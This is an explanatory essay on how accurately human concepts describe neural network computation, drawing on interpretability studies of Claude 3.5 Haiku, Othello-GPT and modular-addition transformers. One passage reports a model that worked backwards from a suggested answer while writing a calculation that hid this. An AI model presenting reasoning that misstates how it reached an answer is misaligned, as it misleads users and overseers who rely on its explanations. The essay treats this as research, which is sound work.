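# How accurately human concepts can describe what a neural network computes

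## What a concept explanation claims and how it can be checked

Neural networks are programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing by hand. Nobody chooses the steps by which a trained network turns an input into an output, so interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards. They often describe their findings in ordinary words, such as that the network "saw a threat to the king" or "is adding the last digits". Statements like these are concept explanations. They describe in human terms what a network represents and how that leads to its output. A concept explanation can be false even when it correctly predicts the network's output, so comparing outputs is not enough to check it.

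Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such a check in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers, who work at the company Anthropic, gave its small commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have met similar sentences in training and stored the answer whole. To test the two-step explanation, the researchers suppressed the part of the model's internal state that they had identified with Texas and switched on a part that they had identified with California. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

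### Activations, features, probes and interventions

The conclusion that the swap supports depends on what the researchers swapped. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a long series of arithmetic steps organised in layers, each of which works on numbers from earlier layers. An activation is the list of numbers that one part of the network produces while it processes an input. Researchers with access to the model can record every activation exactly, but they have no guide to what the numbers mean.

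Researchers can also intervene on the network by setting part of its internal state by hand, letting the rest of the calculation run, and comparing the new output with the one an explanation predicts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, a network for a true-or-false problem with two inputs and two intermediate values. On the input (0, 1), the intermediate values are −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, which means "false" because only a positive output counts as "true". Changing the first intermediate value to 1.34 while keeping the input the same raises the output to 0.48, so the answer becomes "true". This shows that the answer depends on that value, whereas recording the network's ordinary runs would have shown only that the two vary together.

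Single neurons in language models usually respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think this is partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Interpretability researchers therefore look for patterns spread over many of the numbers in an activation, often directions in the space that has one axis per number. A feature is such a pattern, treated as one unit of meaning. "Texas" in the Dallas experiment is a small group of features that the researchers put together by hand because their meanings were related.

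A probe is a more modest tool that tests only whether an activation contains certain information, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. A researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a small classifier on most of them. If the classifier also gets the remaining sentences right, the activation contains the information, but this result does not show whether the network uses it.

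### The features belong to a substitute

The Texas features come from a second network, built to stand in for parts of the original model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) how they built it. They kept the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and replaced the other main kind of component with a "cross-layer transcoder", a network trained to reproduce that component's outputs using only a few of its 30 million features at a time. They labelled features by looking at passages of text that activate them. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered which others. Dallas → Texas → Austin is a path in such a graph, so it directly describes the substitute network rather than the original model.

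The substitute is an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller research model of 18 layers, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test texts that excluded easy cases. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute's numbers match the original's exactly, but they note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism. For example, on a prompt about capitals, a substitute built layer by layer showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version collapses such chains into a single step, so if the original model contains the chain, the graph omits it.

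The swap to California answers part of this worry. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that although the features are the transcoder's, the researchers read the effect off the original model's output. A substitute that misdescribed the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear, but Claude 3.5 Haiku itself produced "Sacramento". Other interventions gave similar evidence. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the activity of the Texas features, left a group labelled "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model produce words that are not capitals. The researchers had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

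Some doubts remain. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they typically push a whole group of features at once, try several layers, and keep the layer with the largest effect. Their graphs predict the effects of a change fairly well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. The graph for the Dallas prompt also contains direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features, so "the model passes through Texas" describes only one of two routes. We also can't tell from this example how common such tidy routes are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

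### Why an explanation needs a stated domain

Suppose a network returns 0 for the input 0 and 4 for the input 2. "It doubles its input" and "it squares its input" both fit these results, but for the input 3, doubling gives 6 and squaring gives 9. If someone offers the first explanation without saying which inputs it covers, no test can refute it, because they can dismiss any failure as outside the intended range. The domain of an explanation is the set of inputs for which someone claims it holds.

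Another reason to state an explanation's domain is that the same part of a real network can do different work on different inputs. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal side of its meaning has little to do with its role on the Dallas prompt, but it might matter on a question about the Texas legislature. Strictly, the attribution graph for the Dallas prompt applies only to that prompt, since the team computes the correction terms and attention patterns afresh for each text. The Oakland prompt, from which the team took the California features, gave a graph of the same shape. This is some evidence that the domain extends to questions about American cities, their states and the capitals of those states, but it gives no evidence about what the features do in a conversation about oil prices.

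### Harding's three criteria, applied to Texas

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse for saying that an internal state represents a property, and turns each into a test for neural networks. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the state to misrepresent the property. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are, so every claim about representation is relative to a set of inputs, such as questions about many cities in many states.

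Her test for information is a successful probe, and the probe's error gives a lower bound on the amount of information. If the questions cover fifty states equally often, an observer who hasn't seen the activation has log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of uncertainty about the state. If a probe's average loss on unseen questions is 0.6 bits, the activation must remove at least 5 of those bits. Lindsey and colleagues ran no such probe for Texas. Their evidence is that the features are active on Texas-related passages and on the Dallas prompt, and that California features replace them on the Oakland prompt. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't settle exactly which property the features represent, because "Texas", "the state containing the city just named" and "Texan public affairs" all fit these few prompts.

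Knowing what information a network contains reveals little about its behaviour. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, argues that information in one brain area, even in a readable format, has no role in generating or explaining behaviour if it never becomes available to the rest of the system. Harding's test for use therefore reduces the information that a state carries about a property, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether performance drops. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in what form the later layers read it, so she asks for an intervention that prevents every plausible probe from recovering it. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because a single activation carries information about several properties at once. To predict the verb in "The man with the children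 waves at us", a model may need both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence, and an imprecise attempt to erase the information about number could damage the information about structure.

There is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features. Replacing them with another state's features changed the answer to that state's capital, which random damage would be unlikely to do. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged, which is some evidence that the intervention met the requirement that everything else stay the same. However, the team suppresses a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

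A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it, because such errors can explain the model's failures. If a state represents Texas, there should be cases where it is active when it shouldn't be and this error accounts for a wrong answer. The swap creates such a case artificially. The model processes a question about Dallas as though the city were in California, and it gives the wrong answer one would expect from that error. A natural case would be a model that receives a question about Kansas City, Missouri, activates Kansas features, and answers "Topeka" instead of "Jefferson City". If the state could never be wrong, the label "Texas" would mean only "whatever makes the model say Austin".

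*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to this list. The first is that tying representation to a task makes each claim less general, so it explains less. The second is that misrepresentation does not belong in a test for representation, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Claims do become less general, but the feature for Texan law and government is a reason to accept this loss. The broader claim assumes that the feature's role stays constant, which researchers would first have to demonstrate. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) raise another difficulty with misrepresentation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm on every input except one, where it goes wrong. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception describes the network perfectly, and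 under that description the network makes no internal error. To call the exception a mistake, one has to prefer the simpler, slightly inaccurate description, as anyone who explains a network in a few words also does. Geiger and colleagues suggest reasons for this preference, including that simpler algorithms may predict better in general.

### Agreement, accuracy and plausibility

"The model looks up the state and then its capital" and "the model has memorised that this sentence ends in Austin" predict the same output for the Dallas prompt. Both have behavioural agreement with the model, meaning that they predict its outputs. Researchers often call this property faithfulness, which can be taken to mean that an explanation also matches the model's internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define that stronger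 property separately. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model over a distribution of data to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer, for inputs from that distribution. Here, "accuracy" refers to this stronger property, the degree to which the states and steps in an explanation match those that produce the output.

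An explanation can be more or less accurate, and its accuracy is defined relative to a domain. The definition also assumes that the network contains a process for the explanation to match, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. They use the term "explanatory optimism" for the further conjecture that people can always understand this process.

Plausibility, by contrast, depends on the reader. An explanation is plausible when it sounds right to a person, and it can sound right for reasons unrelated to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe "just-so stories" that give an illusion of understanding. Ameisen and colleagues found a small example in their own work. From examples of text, they had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5. When they checked it on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other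 in 9. The label looked right because those sums end in 5, but it also covers sums such as 7 + 8 and 2 + 3. They add that such mistakes must be worse for features concerning, say, the refusal of harmful requests, where no one can check every case.

Models also produce plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own. In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the prompt contained a suggested answer to a problem, and the model wrote out a calculation leading to it. The text alone gave a reader no reason to suspect anything unusual, but the features inside the model showed that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead there.

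### Testing a whole algorithm: a worked sum

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, an explanation's states must "closely match" activations, but an explanation in words has one or two named quantities where the network has thousands of numbers. The theory of causal abstraction provides the rule needed to translate between them and a way to test whether the translation is accurate.

Geiger and colleagues set it out as follows. Write the explanation as a small causal model H, with a few variables and a rule for computing each from the others. Treat the network as a much larger causal model L. Then choose a translation τ, which turns states of L into values of H's variables, and a matching translation ω, which turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that the translation covers,

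τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result into the explanation's terms must give the same outcome as translating the change and then making it in the explanation. This condition is stronger than behavioural agreement because it also covers what would happen under interventions.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the explanation has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. The hypothesis is that a particular set of neurons in the network, or a direction in one layer, holds S.

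The test is an interchange intervention. Run the network on a second input, called the source, and record the activation at that location. Then run it on the original input, called the base, but overwrite the location with the recorded activation. Let the source be 6, 3, 1, for which S = 9. If the explanation is right, the network must now compute 9 + 3 and return 12, a number that is the correct sum for neither input. Other hypotheses about the same location lead to other numbers:

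| What the location holds | Value carried over from 6, 3, 1 | Output for 1, 2, 3 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| x + z | 7 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| x + y + z | 10 | 10 |
| nothing that the sum depends on | – | 6 |

All five hypotheses fit the network's ordinary behaviour, since the network adds correctly under each of them. The swap can distinguish them if the source is well chosen. With 4, 5, 6 as the source, S is again 9 and the explanation again predicts 12, but the two closest alternatives also predict 12, as 1 + 11 and 10 + 2. A single successful swap therefore may not rule out the other hypotheses.

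The remedy is to make many swaps and measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps, over pairs of base and source inputs from the domain, in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. If x, y and z each run from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A location that plays no part in the sum would still score 6.7 per cent, because two randomly chosen inputs have the same x + y that often, and the explanation then predicts that the swap will leave the output unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with such a baseline.

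Scores between the floor and 100 per cent are harder to interpret because they don't show how the failures are distributed across inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) demonstrates the problem with partially faithful explanations by testing this task on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and scoring the rival intermediate sums in each layer. If a location scores 80 per cent for x + y, the explanation might always hold on most inputs and fail on an identifiable remainder, in which case limiting it to a narrower domain would make it accurate. The failures could also be scattered across all the inputs, so that no choice of domain would help.

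Whether an explanation fits also depends on how its variables are translated into the network's activations. Trained networks seldom store a variable in a separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Researchers could not find the expected intermediate variable, "this pair matches", in any group of neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of activations. A rotation is a fairly restricted translation, but if the translation is flexible enough, almost any algorithm can be made to fit.

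The swap from Texas to California is similar to an interchange intervention, but a strict version would copy an activation unaltered from the run on the Oakland prompt. Lindsey and colleagues instead chose how strongly to suppress one group of features and switch on another. Replacements that were not American states needed a stronger intervention than those that were. The explanation also has no accuracy score, although it predicts a particular capital for each of the 2,450 possible swaps between different states, using one city per state.

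Even with a perfect score on those swaps, the explanation would omit the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the swaps would not show whether the model uses "Texas" or a neighbouring concept that applies to the same prompts. For any concept explanation, whether its subject is a board game, an addition or a paragraph of English about a model's internal state, we should therefore ask whether the model uses the named concept and how much of what the model does is missing from the explanation.

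## Othello: a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Board games are good test cases for concept explanations because a researcher can work out the true position from the moves and compare it with the state inside the network. In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves and found a record of the board inside it. They described this record in terms of black and white, but the network turned out to track "mine" and "yours" instead.

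### The network and the first probes

The network, called Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 512 numbers in each activation. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it has 25 million parameters. It has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full. Its only task is to predict the next move from the moves so far. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or that C4 is next to B4.

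Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on games from human championships, of which they had about 140,000. On unseen games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, the championship version's 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network's 93.29 per cent. Memorizing the training games can't explain the synthetic version's score. When the team removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest, the new network's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Most later work uses the synthetic version, and "Othello-GPT" refers to that version here unless stated otherwise.

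The team then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. For each possible answer, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, then picks the answer with the largest sum. It did badly, with an error of at least 20.4 per cent in every layer, compared with about 27 per cent or more on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, got the error down to 1.7 per cent, while its error on the untrained network stayed above 25 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board and that this representation was essentially nonlinear.

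The researchers also tested whether the network used the board state that the probe decoded. They adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed, then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions. Each wrong move in the list therefore displaced a legal one and counted as two errors. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

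### Why a linear probe could not read "black"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probe and changed the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These names don't imply that the network has a side, since it predicts both players' moves. With the new labels, the linear probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares in its best layer. In their comparison using black, white and empty, the linear probe was 75 per cent accurate and the nonlinear one 98.7 per cent.

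The two sets of labels are related as follows:

| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| **Black disc** | mine | yours |
| **White disc** | yours | mine |

"Black" means "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. In logical terms it is an exclusive-or: a disc is black when exactly one of the statements "this disc is mine" and "it is white's turn" is true. Suppose an activation stores ownership along one direction and the turn along another. Let m be 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and 0 when white is. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c, where it can choose a, b and c freely, and answers "black" if the score is positive. To be right in all four cells of the table, it needs:

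- a + b + c > 0 (mine, black to move: black)
- c > 0 (yours, white to move: black)
- a + c < 0 (mine, white to move: white)
- b + c < 0 (yours, black to move: white)

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c < 0, so no choice of a, b and c can satisfy all four. A linear probe could get three of the four cells right, but the usual training method penalises confident mistakes, which pushes the probe towards giving black and white equal probability.

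The linear probe's original score fits this account. About 53 per cent of squares in the data are empty. A linear probe can easily recognise these because a square stops being empty once its token appears in the list of moves. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The linear probes for black and white scored between 75 and 80 per cent in the two papers, so they had learnt which squares held discs and almost nothing about the colours.

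The first concept therefore carried the right information in the wrong frame, or choice of labels for the same facts. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "black" into "mine" or "yours" and back without losing anything, but the network's later layers use only "mine" and "yours". This may be because one rule then covers both players: a move is legal if a straight run of "yours" leads from an empty square to a "mine". With colours, the network would need one rule for black and another for white. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that announced the result, also attributes it to the network playing both colours.

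The weak linear probe was a sign that the researchers were using the wrong concepts, but alone it could also have meant that the network had no record of the colours or stored them in some intricate form. The combination of a failed linear probe and a nearly perfect nonlinear one should have raised suspicion, because you would expect this pattern when the researcher's concept is a simple combination of two concepts that the network stores. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the case shows "the danger of *projecting our preconceptions*", because black and white are the sensible categories for a person looking at a board.

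### Had the nonlinear probe already found the board?

One could argue that Li and colleagues had already found the network's representation of the board, and that the later paper only found a more convenient way to read it. Their nonlinear probe recovered the disc colours almost perfectly, and interventions based on it changed the network's predictions as they should. Flipping discs with the new linear directions left 0.10 errors per position, only slightly fewer than the 0.12 left by the nonlinear method.

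This is right about their main claim, because the network does hold the state of the board and use it. But it is wrong about the concept, because a nonlinear probe can do the translation itself with a single hidden unit. The quantity 1 − m − t + 2·max(0, m + t − 1) equals 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one in every cell of the table. The probe's success shows that the activations contain the information needed to compute "black", but that information may be combined only in the probe. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several descriptions of the state are readable from a network, a probe can't show which one the network uses.

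The flipping experiments don't settle the matter directly either, because on any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. Both descriptions therefore predict the same new legal moves. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" comes from the form of the intervention. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for each square to the activations, whereas the earlier method needed repeated adjustments guided by the probe. If the network stored black and white, a fixed "mine" vector would have to push towards black on one turn and towards white on the next. They also found that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, attend to only one player's moves. At each new move, these heads switch between the odd-numbered and the even-numbered moves, as a calculation in terms of "mine" and "yours" would require.

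It is less clear whether every network has one correct frame. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. In Othello the choice matters because the two labels lead to different predictions about how the network will respond to a fixed vector. If two frames led to the same predictions about every intervention, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience.

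The improved description still leaves out some structure. It uses a separate set of directions for each of the 64 squares, so it doesn't capture what "A4 is mine" and "B4 is mine" have in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and looks for the structure that these directions share.

### Many local rules

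In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons proposed that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each cover a few squares, rather than a general procedure. One neuron in the second layer responds when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the record for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". That is correct if the new disc has just captured the two next to it, but the neuron also responds in some positions where B4 or C4 is still "mine", and later layers then have to correct the result. The rule doesn't apply to similar rows elsewhere on the board. The researchers also found 610 neurons in the later layers that each detect, with very few errors, a group of disc patterns that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but a collection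 of rules was their best guess.

The design of the network makes such rules likely. A person would follow a game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network doing this would need as many layers as the longest game has moves. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't update the board move by move. They also found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that removing this feature changes its predictions in roughly the expected way, with 0.486 errors per position compared with 1.686 without the intervention.

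It would therefore be a projection to say that the network replays the game, but we can still say that it represents the board, because the local rules write to that representation and read from it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* combines the two findings by describing a network that updates its board state and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper searches for the rules that individual neurons follow in this process.

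### Tests of behaviour

A separate challenge comes from tests that don't examine the network's internal state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal next moves is a weak test because different positions often allow many of the same moves. They instead tested whether a network accepts the same long continuations after two openings that lead to the same position, and whether it distinguishes openings that lead to different positions. They also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones and checked whether it could finish the game without an illegal move.

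| Test | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|
| Same position: accepts the same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different positions: share of the differences it draws that are real | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Different positions: share of the real differences it draws | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games when random legal moves replace 10 per cent of its moves | 0.05 | 0.97 |

They state in their abstract that, in every domain they studied, the networks' world models are far less coherent than they appear. In Othello, this is true only of the championship network. The synthetic network, which was used in most of the probing work, passes every test, and they write that it "recovers the true world model". However, the same-position score must be based mostly on early positions, because they drew those positions from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached, and random games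 diverge quickly.

The championship network plays illegal moves after a small departure from expert play. It learnt from experts, who ignore many legal moves, which could explain why it doesn't accept every legal continuation, but not why it plays illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues say that existing tests did not separate the two networks, although Li and colleagues had found some evidence of a difference with nonlinear probes. The lowest probe error was 9.4 per cent for the championship network and 1.7 per cent for the synthetic one.

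Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested what a network draws on when it learns something new. They assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other positions. If the new learning builds on the board, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The networks trained on Othello showed this pattern only weakly. Their answers followed the set of legal next moves more closely than the board, so two different boards with the same legal moves tended to get the same answer.

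The 2025 result shows a limit on what the representation does, but it doesn't show that the board is missing. In the network that Li and colleagues studied, the nonlinear probe could still read the board after the last layer with an error of 4.6 per cent. A network can compute the board, use it to find the legal moves, and then build mainly on the legal moves when trained on another task. The 2025 result is a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT would quickly learn to count discs, for example, but it has less bearing on an explanation of how the network predicts legal moves.

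### Replications

Several groups have found similar representations in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear representation generally becomes clearer with depth, that intervening on it at certain layers affects the next move, and that the network starts to use it about halfway through. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models with different designs on Othello. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and find that the models learnt very similar board features.

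The most informative replication is *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained new eight-layer networks on Othello and on variants of it, sometimes two games to a network. In one variant, enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every game. In networks trained on two games, directions found with ordinary Othello could also alter the network's internal board in the variant almost as well as directions found with the variant itself. These networks thus use the same format for both sets of rules, which would be surprising if the probes were picking up shortcuts specific to one game.

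Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens, so that a different token stood for each square. The directions for the two versions of the game at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (identical directions score 1). After a single rotation of the space in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. Rotating the activations themselves let the network predict the right moves in the scrambled version at nearly every layer. The network had therefore learnt the layout of the game rather than habits tied to particular tokens. One weakness is that the researchers, like Nanda and colleagues, add the vectors at all eight layers at once, which they acknowledge may be more than necessary. This shows that the directions can control the output, but gives less evidence about where the network normally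 reads them.

Chawla and colleagues define a world model as an internal representation from which the state of the process behind the data can be reconstructed. It need not include a way to work out what happens next, which removes much of the conflict with the bag of heuristics. But the definition is too broad by itself, because anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The finding is substantial because a linear probe can read the board from the network's internal representation, and changing that representation changes the predicted moves.

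### What "it represents the board" can claim

For positions from random legal play, we can say that Othello-GPT records whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours", and that its predictions of legal moves depend on this record. The interventions on unreachable positions extend this claim to boards that differ by one square from those the network computes, but not to arbitrary arrangements of discs. At 99.6 per cent accuracy over 64 squares, the record has about one wrong square for every four positions, so up to one position in four could contain a mistake.

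The claim is weakest late in the game. If the network always worked out the board and then the legal moves, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves are sometimes readable first, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. The probes also become less accurate towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by discs. Yet changing the board record still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network was still using it. Most likely the network uses both the board and the simpler cues, in which case an explanation of a late move that mentions only the board leaves out part of the calculation.

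## Arithmetic: accurate explanations that need mathematical words

Explanations of networks that do arithmetic need mathematical words such as cosine, frequency and remainder, whereas everyday words were enough to explain Othello-GPT once researchers had replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". These explanations of arithmetic can be very accurate, and for the smallest networks researchers can check them on every possible input.

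### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The network had a single layer, with 512 neurons after its attention heads. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The team trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these correctly but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

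From the network's weights and activations, the team worked out the procedure it had learnt. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. The whole number k is the frequency, and it determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, and trigonometric identities make this possible using only the stored values. With w = 2πk/p:

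cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The network then gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, that is, when c is the right answer.

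Take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6. The cosine and sine for 3 are −0.90 and 0.43, and those for 6 are 0.62 and −0.78. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum. These are also the coordinates of the number 2, because 9 and 2 are the same point on a circle of seven numbers. The scores are then:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
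| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The answer 2 has the highest score by a wide margin. With p = 113 and k = 1, however, the two candidates next to the right answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could change which candidate scores highest. The network avoids this by adding the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score −1.97. Other candidates score high at some frequencies and low at others.

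### What happened when frequencies were removed

The team first tested whether this formula describes the network's output. They replaced the network's 1.4 million scores, 113 for each pair of inputs, with the sum of cosines, fitting one weight for each of the five frequencies. The sum explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. A perfect reconstruction would explain 100 per cent, and always guessing the mean would explain 0.

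They then removed frequencies from the network's output scores and measured the loss, an error measure that is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other did not raise it. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. The loss was already close to zero, so this made no practical difference, but it shows that the network's right answers do not depend on the part of the scores that the explanation omits. They also deleted the ten directions in the neuron layer that carry the cosines and sines, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

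The evidence about individual neurons is less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance, and replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Such formulas fit the other 79 less well.

The explanation also accounts for the delay in training, although the team did not use that delay to construct it. During the first 1,400 passes, the network learnt its training pairs without using the five frequencies. The circular procedure then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but the network's answers to unseen pairs remained poor. They improved only in the next stage, as training removed the memorised answers. So "it adds by rotating around a circle" is true of the finished network but not of the network at pass 1,400, although both answer the training pairs correctly.

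### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this procedure the "clock" and report that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention, which lets it multiply quantities that depend on its two inputs, learnt the clock. In another network, they fixed the attention so that it always treated both numbers alike. This network also arranged the numbers on circles and answered every sum correctly, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

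The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. Zhong and colleagues therefore call the procedure the "pizza". It needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, and it gives candidate c the score

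|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In the example with p = 7, the first factor is 0.22 for 3 + 6 but 1 for 1 + 1, although both sums have the answer 2. A clock would give the right answer the same score in both cases, while a pizza would give it a much lower score for 3 + 6. Both pick the same answer, so comparing their answers with the network's can't show which explanation is correct.

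Unlike the clock, the pizza cannot pick out an answer when two numbers lie opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores the same. On a 12-hour dial, this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, which have different answers. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while the clock network got every sum right with three.

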